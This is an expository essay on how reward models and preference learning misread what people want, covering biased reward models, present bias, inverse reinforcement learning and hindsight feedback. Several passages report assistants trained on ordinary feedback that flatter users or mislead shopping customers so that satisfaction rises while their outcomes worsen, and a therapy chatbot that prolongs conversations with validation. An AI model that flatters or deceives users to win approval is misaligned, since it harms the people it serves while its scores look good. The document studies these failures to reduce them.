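A reward model may favour the wrong response for reasons other than temptation, such as a quirk of style in the comparison data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of responses: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models.

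The reward models and three commercial language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed more than half the time. Across all five features, people on average mildly disliked having more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while a reward model favoured it (+0.36).

Part of the explanation is in the training data. When only one of two responses in the reward models' data contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time; for lists, the figure was 65.5%. In a Bradley-Terry model, these shares correspond to score differences of about 0.18 and 0.64. Even the smaller difference makes the response with jargon score higher every time two responses are otherwise equal, so an assistant trained on such scores can end up using jargon far more often than annotators chose it.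 The annotators may have chosen the responses with jargon for some other quality that tends to accompany it.

This kind of amplification can happen without temptation. A preference for lists would presumably be just as strong in choices made a week ahead, so asking people at a calmer time wouldn't remove it. Further training on pairs that marked the answer with the exaggerated feature as worse lowered the disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. A developer can use this remedy only after deciding that a feature is undesirable, which is easy for padding but harder for warmth.

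Flattery is the feature closest to short-term pull. Human judges chose the flattering answer only about half the time, and the reward models favoured it about as often. The commercial models used as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. But the human judges had little reason to enjoy the flattery, because it was aimed at someone else and responded to opinions that a language model had written. The results support the view that raters are less tempted than users, and suggest that replacing human comparisons with AI ones could make an assistant more flattering.

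Some of a reward model's biases may also predate its training on comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". An earlier study had found this contrast even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons.

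The same difference was already present in the underlying language models before any training on preferences. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was surprisingly durable. So when a reward model scores a warm response higher than a plain one, the raters may have had little influence on that result.

Neither explanation accounts for everything. Meta's three versions started from the same model and differed only in the weight on hearts, so that model's inherited taste can't explain why one version received 28% more hearts. The heart reward model could have added a taste of its own, but real users confirmed its predictions. OpenAI's episode is harder to interpret because several things changed at once, and inherited taste or a stylistic bias could have contributed to the flattery.

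### Training on tempted and calm picks

None of these studies trained reward models on comparisons the same people made both when tempted and when calm. Researchers could do so by adapting the homework experiment proposed earlier to test whether raters are tempted. Each student would compare responses at two times instead of one, judging some pairs a week before the homework is due and other pairs from the same pool on the evening it is due. Students would sometimes receive a response they had picked in advance and sometimes one they had picked that evening, so both sets of choices would have consequences. As in the earlier experiment, half the students would learn how well each kind of help works.

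The researchers would then train one reward model on the advance picks and another on the picks made in the moment. They would train a third on a second batch of advance picks to measure how much two reward models differ through noise alone. Rewriting the responses to match in length and format would limit stylistic biases.

By the long-run standard, scores from the advance picks stand in for w and scores from the other picks for w + t. The researchers could therefore estimate the sign of Cov(w, w + t) before training any assistant, by checking whether the two sets of scores move in opposite directions across many responses to the same prompt. They do for the student, for whom the lesson scores 1.8 higher than the solution in advance but 0.6 lower on the night. Present bias shrinks the advance scores, but shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the sign of the covariance.

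If both reward models start from Gemma, they inherit its bias toward words about relationships. This makes their scores look more alike than the choices they were trained on, which could hide a harmful result. Training one from Llama and the other from Gemma, then repeating the training with the base models swapped, would reduce this problem.

To test for amplification, the researchers would use the reward model trained on in-the-moment picks to select the highest-scoring of 4, 16 and 64 responses. New participants would judge the selected responses a week before they needed them. If their approval fell as the number of candidates rose, while the reward score went up, selection would be amplifying short-term pull. If approval rose, but more slowly than under the reward model trained on advance picks, short-term pull would be reducing the benefit of selection without doing net harm. The test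 would not detect a problem with Walter's evenings, because he makes the same choice at both times.

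## Whether welfare can be inferred from tempted choices

A developer who has only user feedback has only the choices people made in the moment. A learning system would have to infer what people want from these choices, much as we guess that a friend who smokes every day would like to stop. The branch of machine learning that makes such inferences is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Most of its methods assume that people choose well apart from random error. A reluctant smoker doesn't fit this assumption, because he makes the same error every day. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model could predict such a smoker's behaviour well and still get his values wrong.

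### Routes past a donut shop

Evans and colleagues built a learner that can explain a choice by temptation or mistaken belief as well as by preference. They tested it on simulated people walking to lunch through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place has one value on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be enjoyable at first and disappointing afterwards.

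Some of these people discount hyperbolically: they divide the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. If k is 1 and each step is one day, such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Their plans reverse as under present bias, but the pull of the earlier reward grows gradually as it gets closer.

The learner works in three steps:

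1. It starts with a range of possible people. Each combines values for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a discount strength, a degree of randomness and a type. The type is either someone who doesn't discount, someone naive about her own lapses or someone sophisticated. Every combination within set limits is equally likely at the start.
2. For each possible person, it calculates how likely she would be to take the observed route. A naive person plans as if she will stick to the plan, while a sophisticated one predicts what she will do when she reaches the donut shop.
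3. It combines the two with Bayes' rule: P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person).

Suppose a walker takes the shortest path to the cafe, which passes the farther donut branch, and goes in for a donut. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the nearer branch. The learner infers that she either chose very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut once she is at the door.

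A second walker takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids this branch. A sophisticated person with the same values would take this detour as a commitment choice, to keep away from an option she expects to give in to. But the longer route also passes the noodle shop, and she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner can assign a probability to each explanation, so it doesn't have to treat every odd route as a sign of temptation.

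In a third case, a walker has a donut on two days and takes the detour to the cafe on another. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the cafe, and a higher one if its prior assumes less randomness in her choices.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. When 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her choose the cafe before, they found temptation the most plausible explanation for both the lapse and the detour. Two smaller groups without that background wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. So people infer temptation mostly when they already have a reason to think the person wants something else. For the three lunches, 54% of 50 people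 thought the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but it is too close to an even split to show much.

Agreement with onlookers is also a limited test, because nobody knows what a simulated walker "really" wanted, and the onlookers may share the assumptions built into the model. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards of evaluation.

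### Two students and the same pick

A preference comparison gives a learner much less information than a walk does, because the student who clicks "solve it for me" takes no route that could show what she set out to do. When she chooses, her present bias reduces the lesson's later benefit from 9 to 5.4, so she acts as if the lesson were worth 9.4 and the solution 10.

A classmate with no present bias might dislike learning, so that the later benefit is worth only 5.4 to her. She also compares 10 with 9.4 and picks the solution about 65% of the time. In the long run, the lesson is better for the first student, by 13 to 10, while the solution is better for her classmate. But a learning algorithm that initially assigns the two explanations equal probability will still do so after ten thousand choices made on the night.

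The two students choose differently when they must commit to one of the two responses a week ahead. The present-biased student commits to the lesson about 86% of the time, while her classmate does so only 35% of the time. Each choice of the lesson therefore multiplies the odds that a student is present-biased by about 2.4. If she chooses it three times in a row, the probability that she is present-biased rises from 50% to 93%.

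Suppose a developer lets each student either switch off solutions for next week or keep both kinds of help. Ignoring the randomness in their choices, a present-biased student who foresees her lapse switches solutions off, because she values having only the lesson at 7.8 and otherwise expects to end up with a solution worth 6. Her classmate keeps both. But a naive present-biased student may look just like the classmate, since she expects to choose the lesson anyway and sees no need to switch anything off. Accepting a restriction is therefore better evidence of temptation than refusing one is evidence against it. Accepting also helps rule out the possibility that a student changes her mind only because she has learned more, since someone who merely expects to know more by next week has a reason to keep her options open.

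### Why more behaviour is not enough

Commitment choices helped because the learner was considering only two kinds of student. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens when a learner makes no assumptions about how people turn wants into actions. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together.

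They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour in question. They then construct three absurd explanations that fit whatever a person does. Applied to the student, they are:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
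- She wants the opposite of what she does at each moment, and fails perfectly.

The second is close to defining welfare as whatever a person chooses, which some defenders of revealed preference were willing to do.

Scientists usually reject far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that produces the behaviour directly. The programs for the three absurd explanations are only a few lines longer than that, so these explanations are among the simplest available. This holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

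A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this detail makes sensible explanations longer than absurd ones. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward from its exact opposite. If we reverse both what the student wants and how she pursues it, her behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

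More observation would not help either, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including every commitment choice. Nobody would seriously propose that the student wants the opposite of everything she does, but a third student, again with invented numbers, is much harder to dismiss. She gets the same later benefit from a lesson as the unbiased classmate, 5.4, and judges her options correctly on the night. A week ahead, however, she mistakenly counts relief at only 60% of what it will be worth to her, so the solution seems worth 6 and the lesson 2.4 + 5.4, or 7.8.

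| Student | Picks solving on the night | Picks solving a week ahead | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undervalues later benefits when relief is close | 65% | 14% | Lesson, 13 to 10 |
| Unbiased, dislikes learning | 65% | 65% | Solution, 10 to 9.4 |
| Undervalues relief from a distance | 65% | 14% | Solution, 10 to 9.4 |

The first and third students need different assistants, but they make the same choices at both times, so we can't tell them apart however many binding choices between these responses we observe. Bernheim and Rangel allowed that people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and the third student is such a person.

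A learner needs a *normative assumption* to choose between the first and third students. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for a belief, not derived from observation, about which wants, and which ways of pursuing them, are reasonable. Evans and colleagues' learner makes such an assumption when it treats discounting as a distortion and the underlying values as the person's preferences. People must make these assumptions about each other too, because they routinely judge that someone is acting against her own wishes, and they often agree. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

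Examining the calculation behind a choice might narrow down what the person wants. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand decides to call. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he will. She calls in both cases, but the calculation differs. This is only a suggestion, because reading that calculation in a human brain would require knowing what each part of it represents.

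It may still be possible to infer what people want from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, could be sufficient. Their result means that a good fit to behaviour can't justify these assumptions, so anyone who uses them has to defend them on other grounds.

### When the learner knows the bias

Even if the student is known to be present-biased with a β of 0.6, a learning algorithm may be unable to infer from her choices what is best for her. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

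A gym membership illustrates the problem. Buying the membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefit, worth 30, comes one step after that. The person divides the value of any cost or benefit t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, more than the 0 from going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

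Her next choice depends on her type. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that she would skip the exercise, so she never joins. The three types would behave identically if they discounted exponentially, by the same proportion for each further period of delay, because only then do plans never reverse.

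Skalse and Abate then suppose that a learner has unlimited data and knows both how the person discounts and which type she is. They show that if she is naive or sophisticated and chooses with some randomness, the learner can infer only how much better one action looks to her than another at each point, not how that advantage divides between now and later.

In the student's case, the learner observes that she treats the lesson as worth 9.4 on the night. That fits a lesson worth 4 now and 9 later, as before, but it fits equally well a lesson worth 9.4 in immediate enjoyment and nothing later. Without present bias, she would value the first lesson at 13 and the second at 9.4, compared with 10 for the solution. So knowing her β exactly doesn't settle whether she should have the lesson.

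Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment where actions affect what happens next. If two kinds of discounting weigh the next step differently, as a β of 0.6 and a β of 1 do, behaviour under one does not give enough information to determine the best plan under the other.

Advance choices can still be useful. The theorem allows a separate reward for every step, so committing could itself be pleasant or unpleasant. But if the learner also assumes that a lesson is worth the same to a student whichever day she chose it, her choice a week ahead is informative. A student with 9 to gain later would usually pick the lesson, while one who gets all the benefit at once would pick the solution about 59% of the time. The assumption is plausible for homework, but less so for Nadia if praise on a lonely evening is a different good from praise on a Sunday.

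### Return visits

Users rarely make commitment choices unless a company offers them, but every company knows when its users come back. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta propose using the timing of return visits to separate useful content from tempting content. They expect a session that was only tempting to bring a user back soon or not at all, and a useful session to keep bringing the user back for longer.

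They model a user's visits with a Hawkes process, a formula seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

rate of visits now = μ + sum over past visits of [a₁ k₁ e^(−k₁ × age) + a₂ k₂ e^(−k₂ × age)]

Here μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and age is the time since a past visit. Each session is expected to directly trigger a₁ extra visits through its moreishness and a₂ through its usefulness. These effects decay at rates k₁ and k₂, and the model assumes that the effect of moreishness fades faster (k₁ > k₂).

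Suppose, for illustration, that k₁ is 2 per day and k₂ is 0.1 per day. About 86% of the extra visits due to moreishness then come within a day, and practically none come after a week. Only about 10% of those due to usefulness come within a day, and half come after the first week. Two sessions could therefore trigger the same number of extra visits but at very different times. The company can compare what a user saw with when she came back to estimate what tempts her and what she finds useful, and then rank content by usefulness alone.

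Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data from this model would reveal both effects. They also report that the method recovered the effects from synthetic data and that recommendations based on it served simulated users better than ones based on engagement. These tests show that the method works if the model is right, but they can't show that the slow effect in real people is usefulness.

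Habit is the obvious reason to doubt that welfare can be inferred from tempted choices. The habits in the screen-time experiment lasted for weeks, and a smoker may return to the same shop for thirty years. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave long-term addiction out of their model, which limits the model's usefulness for a chatbot that someone talks to every night.

The opposite error is also possible with an AI assistant. If a lesson teaches a student to solve the problems herself, she may not come back. The method would then favor giving her the solutions, since she would need help again the next week. It seems better suited to news or music, where people who are well served still want more, than to help that people should eventually stop needing.

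### Stated regret

A developer could also ask people whether they regret a choice. Neither Evans and colleagues' learner nor Agarwal and colleagues' uses such answers. The reluctant smoker would say yes at once. The next morning, the present-biased student would probably wish she had taken the lesson, while her unbiased classmate would be content. Unlike a commitment choice, regret doesn't require people to foresee a lapse, so it can also identify naive people.

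People also regret mistakes that have nothing to do with temptation. A student who underestimated how much the lesson would help may regret her choice when she sees her exam results. Asking whether she would choose the same again, given what she knew that evening, could help distinguish this mistake from temptation. A misinformed student can honestly say yes, while a present-biased one has to say no. But many people would struggle to remember what they knew, and hindsight makes most outcomes look more predictable than they were.

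Stated regret is also weak evidence. Someone may say she regrets an evening of scrolling because that is the respectable answer, and then do the same the next night. Giving up money or options to prevent a repeat would be more convincing. Regret also can't distinguish the first student from the third, who undervalues relief both before and after she feels it. She may regret the evening the next morning because she thinks too little of the relief it gave her.

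### When users steer on purpose

People who know that a system is learning from their choices may choose differently. Someone might skip a video she would have enjoyed to avoid being shown many more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth doing if the system maximises engagement.

The model builds on the potato-chip host's problem. The user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with each item, and the impulsive system 1 decides for how long. The AI system offers either tempting items, which hold everyone's attention longer, or worthwhile ones. Some users are better off with tempting items, and others, like Nadia, with worthwhile ones. If users like Nadia engage with everything, the AI system can't distinguish them from the first group. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps conversations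 going with emotional validation while delaying the user's progress.

If enough users are like Nadia, their readiness to refuse flattery can lead the system to start with candour. Otherwise it starts with flattery, and she has to show that she is different. Suppose, as before, that a candid reply is worth 10 to her and a flattering one 6, and that each interaction counts γ times as much to her as the one before, where γ is below 1. She can accept flattery and get 6 every time, or refuse once, get nothing, and receive candid replies worth 10 from then on. Refusing is better for her if 10γ is greater than 6.

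Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many interactions ahead she takes into account. She steers the system only if

horizon > r(worthwhile) / [r(worthwhile) − r(tempting)]

where r is what an item is worth to her. For Nadia this is 10/4, or 2.5 interactions. If flattery were worth 9 to her instead of 6, she would have to look 10 interactions ahead. The closer the tempting option comes to the worthwhile one, the more patience it takes to escape it, though she also loses less each time by staying. A user who falls short of the horizon engages fully with the tempting items, just as the system would like.

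A small, slightly annoying button for showing disinterest makes steering easier. Nadia can then signal what she wants without giving up the whole reply. The required horizon becomes

[r(worthwhile) − (r(tempting) × L − c)] / [r(worthwhile) − r(tempting)]

where c is the cost of pressing the button and L is how long a worthwhile item holds her attention as a share of how long a tempting one does. The formula applies when c is small. If flattering conversations last twice as long as candid ones, L is 0.5. With a cost of 1, the horizon falls from 2.5 to 2 when flattery is worth 6 to her, and from 10 to 6.5 when it is worth 9. The cost is part of what makes the signal believable, because users who like flattery have no reason to pay it.

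The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that the system understands their strategies, and that system 2 fully controls whether they engage. Nadia gives in on Monday evening, exactly when the result depends on her refusing. Present bias would also raise the patience required, because she would have to give up an immediate reply for better ones later. A button she could press on Sunday would avoid both problems.

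Steering also makes choices harder to interpret. If Nadia rejects a flattering reply to influence later ones, a reward model that treats her click as a plain comparison will underestimate how much she liked that reply. This error may work in her favour, since it pushes the scores towards what she wants in the long run. But she can steer only a system that adapts to her, and her clicks have almost no influence on an assistant trained on millions of other people's comparisons.

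### Which self each method serves

Each method of using choices or regrets as evidence of welfare gives more weight to a person at one time than at another, or to one part of her than to another. The table lists the assumption behind each method and a person who could reasonably object to it.

| Evidence or method | Whose judgment counts | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues' learner | The person's values before any discounting | The student who undervalues relief from a distance |
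| Commitment choices | The self who plans ahead | Someone who plans to work through every evening of the year |
| Return visits | The self who keeps coming back after the first pull fades | A smoker of thirty years |
| Stated regret | The self who looks back | Schelling, who doubted that gratitude afterwards settles whether the agony was worth it |
| Shirali's model | System 2, which decides whether to engage | Nadia, if comfort on a lonely evening matters more than she admits on Sunday |

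Neither Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem nor Skalse and Abate's results give a reason to favour any one of these selves. Skalse and Abate say that once plans can reverse, there is no longer one clear sense in which one way of acting is better than another.

A learner could avoid taking sides by reporting its estimates separately instead of combining them into one score. If it estimated the student's β at 0.6 and the lesson's later benefit at 9, someone who goes by her long-run preference would give her the lesson, while Bernheim and Rangel's rule would still leave the two responses unranked. Since both sides would accept the same description of her psychology, they would disagree only about what she should get.

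## Whether better feedback or written standards can close the gap

A developer has alternatives to training on whatever people click. It can ask people to rate a response after they have seen its results, give less weight to choices it distrusts, reword the question, or track whether people come back. It can also write down what a good response is and train the assistant on that. Several of these remedies should work well against mistaken beliefs, but there is much less evidence that any of them works against temptation.

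### Rating a response after its consequences

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat can only go by what she now believes about the television she is buying, and the assistant has just shaped those beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary feedback therefore rewards an assistant for raising expectations. They distinguish two quantities:

- *Foresight value* is the utility the customer expects, given her beliefs after the conversation.
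- *Hindsight value* is the utility a separate model of the world predicts for her, without having read the conversation.

A false claim about the television can raise its foresight value, however bad the television is, but not the other model's estimate of its quality.

One remedy is to show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. For example, a simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy. A world model predicts whether each purchase meets her needs, and an evaluator who sees this prediction picks the store with the better service. Training then proceeds as usual. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant gains nothing by trying to influence it, because its replies don't affect the prediction.

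Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each task, the chatbot could see the features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. They measured true utility by scoring the outcome. If a customer needs 8K resolution and the store has two 8K televisions, at $1,438 and $1,860, she scores 1 for buying the cheaper one, 1,438/1,860 (about 0.77) for the more expensive one, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a set without 8K.

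They trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task, with a larger Llama model playing both the customer and the evaluator. Under ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. In one shopping run, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and utility at −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. When the assistant's own small base model simulated the outcomes, utility still reached 0.12.

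Two hundred Americans then did a shopping task with one of two trained assistants. They rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and returns served as the measure of regret.

| Measure | Ordinary feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
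| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. This is good evidence that ordinary feedback can reward deception and that hindsight can reduce it. But the task was short, the purchases were made up, and the training comparisons came from a simulated evaluator. When 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, the majority agreed with that evaluator every time. This is reassuring for shopping, but it is little evidence about what people choose on lonely evenings.

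Feedback given in hindsight can also miss an assistant's mistakes. In one published example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have found that it had adjustable racks. The simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper model, so training would have done little to discourage the omission.

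Distant consequences are harder still. Liang and colleagues prove that after N steps of hindsight, whatever the evaluator hasn't yet seen can change the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor per step and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in a step. If γ is 0.99 per day and daily rewards run from 0 to 1, the largest possible difference is 100. A week of hindsight leaves up to 92 of that unseen, and a year leaves about 2.5. A buyer can learn about a television in a day, but Nadia would need many months to learn what candid criticism had done for her novel.

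### Whether hindsight removes temptation

In the shopping experiment, the researchers assigned each participant a requirement, and people bought the wrong item because the assistant had misinformed them, not because they were tempted. The homework example, with the same invented numbers as before, suggests how hindsight might help with temptation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each of three students would favour the lesson.

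| Student | On the night | On the night, after simulated exam results | After the real exam | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimates what the lesson will bring | 12% | 95% | 95% | Lesson |
| Present-biased | 35% | 35% | 95% | Lesson |
| Undervalues relief from a distance | 35% | 35% | 86% | Solution |

Simulated results correct the first student's mistake but don't help the present-biased student, who already knows what the lesson is worth. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether a vivid enough simulation would reduce a bias like hers. A paid rater shown the same results would favour the lesson, but the rater wouldn't share the student's present bias even without them.

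Waiting until after the exam to collect feedback helps the present-biased student because both the relief and the exam are then in the past. It misleads the developer about the third student, who values past relief at only 60% of its worth. Waiting is also slow, and a student can experience only one of the two responses, so to compare them she has to imagine how the other would have turned out or rely on a model's prediction.

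Evaluators who use the simulation also rely on the world model's predictions. If the model tends to predict that lessons pay off, evaluators will favour lessons even for students who quickly forget what they learned. Keeping the predictions independent of the assistant's replies removes the incentive to deceive, but the predictions can still be wrong.

### Giving less weight to suspect picks

A cheaper remedy keeps the comparisons a developer already has and trusts some of them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a scale s to the Bradley-Terry formula:

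P(A over B) = sigmoid(s × [r(A) − r(B)])

They call this scale the rationality parameter. Developers usually give it the same value for every comparison, which treats all picks as equally reliable. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced a particular pick, and set

s = sigmoid(k × [θ − D])

where θ is the level of suspicion at which s falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, a pick with a D of 0.3 gets a scale of 0.88 and a pick with a D of 0.7 gets 0.12.

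Suppose three people pick a biased answer for every one who picks the sound answer. An ordinary reward model scores the biased answer higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If the biased picks are instead given a scale of 0.12 and the sound picks a scale of 0.88, the sound answer scores higher by about 1.4. With this three-to-one split, the sound answer scores higher whenever the scale for its picks is more than three times the scale for the biased picks.

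The method scores each choice rather than the situation in which it was made, so someone who avoids a common fallacy on a tricky question keeps her full influence. A rule that discounted every answer to a tricky question would lose some of the best evidence.

Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on a set of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. They simulated the human choices, marking the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of cases. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

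| Biased picks for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, ordinary training | Unbiased answers, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training increased a three-quarters majority for the biased answer to near-unanimity. Reweighting prevented this without a significant drop in performance on a general test of truthfulness. It also beat ordinary training by a wide margin on a second, much smaller set of questions, but with only 21 test questions, its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance.

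The improvement depended almost entirely on how well the judging model detected the bias. For types of bias that it detected more than 85% of the time, unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For types where it did little better than guessing, they rose by 1 point at most. Horter and colleagues had also corrected the judge with 20 labelled examples per type of bias, reversing its verdicts where they tended to be wrong. Since most of the simulated human picks were wrong, the information about which answer was right must have come largely from the judge. Their comparisons of the method with fixed and random scales don't show how much the picks added to the judge's verdicts.

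The remedy is harder to apply to temptation because it was tested on questions for which the researchers could designate an unbiased answer. Horter and colleagues mention the pull of immediate rewards as one bias that can distort comparisons. But the present-biased student and her classmate who dislikes learning both pick the solution 65% of the time, and a judge who sees only the pick can't tell which of them made it. If the judge gives picks of the lesson a scale more than 65/35 (about 1.9) times that of picks of the solution, the reward model will rank the lesson first for both students. That ranking serves the present-biased student but goes against what her classmate wants.

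Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's picks only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the gambler's fallacy, where the person would usually accept the correction once somebody explained it. But Joan has already heard the case for candour and still wants praise, so there may be nothing to correct.

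A developer could apply the idea more modestly by recording when people make their picks. It would give a lower scale to all picks made on the night, whichever response won, and a higher scale to picks made a week ahead. The developer wouldn't have to guess at anybody's motives. But this method still favours what people choose in advance over what they choose in the moment, and it requires advance picks, which almost no developer collects.

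### Changing the question

A developer can try to get different answers from people instead of correcting their answers afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied how much people's comparisons depend on how someone asks for them in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared short segments of a video game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

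One way to compare two stretches is to add up the points scored in each, which the researchers call *partial return*. Another is to measure how far each fell short of the best possible play, which they call *regret*, a technical term unrelated to the emotion. In the basic version of the game, comparing by regret amounts to counting where the vehicle ends up as well as what it has scored.

Suppose the vehicle starts seven moves from the goal. In one stretch it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1. In the other it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, scoring −3. The first stretch has the higher partial return, but it leaves the vehicle ten moves from the goal, while the second leaves it four moves away. If there are no other coins on the board, the totals after reaching the goal are 39 and 43, and the second stretch has the lower regret.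 Like the student's finished homework, the coins look better only when later consequences are left out.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each standard by displaying the relevant number beside each stretch, teaching people to calculate it, or only rewording the question.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
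| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching the calculation | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teaching it, then switching to a new game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small | Not statistically significant |

Showing people the number works only if the developer already knows what each outcome is worth to them, and then the developer has little need to ask. Teaching people to calculate regret didn't carry over to a new game, which the researchers think happened because the calculation tired them. The control group's choices also already matched regret more closely than partial return, which left less room for improvement.

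Rewording the question is the easiest change to make on a labelling form. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", the narrower question of which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted people towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random tunnels, asking which path people would prefer "to start with" shifted their picks significantly, but towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these results are hints at most.

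The experiments don't involve temptation either. The researchers told participants what everything in the game was worth, and the participants didn't crave the coins. A student who is asked "Which response will you be glad of next week?" might name the lesson and then take the solution. Like stated regret, her answer would be useful but weak evidence, because she gives up nothing by saying it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments that suggest a way to give such an answer consequences. When people believed their judgments would shape a learning system, they sometimes went against their own inclinations in order to instil norms they approved of. If the student knew that tonight's pick would determine how the assistant treats her next week, she would be choosing partly for next week, where her present bias matters less. For this to work, the assistant would have to actually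 adapt to her.

### Retention and later surveys

Recommender platforms adopted slower signals because the fast ones were misleading. Ranking videos by clicks promoted those with misleading titles and thumbnails, so in 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people went on watching. But people also watch things they don't value, so YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the answers of the many viewers who don't respond.

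AI companies face the same choice. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also considers whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

Retention, the share of users still using a product after some period, filters out some bad responses. A customer who buys the wrong television on an assistant's advice may not ask it again. But habit can keep people coming back to something that no longer serves them. In the earlier invented example, a user's enjoyment of a chatbot falls from 5 to 3 over 20 conversations while habit adds 2 to its attraction. If she could spend the same time on something worth 4, she will still open the app, because its total attraction is 5. She then counts as a retained user, even though she loses 1 each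 time she opens it.

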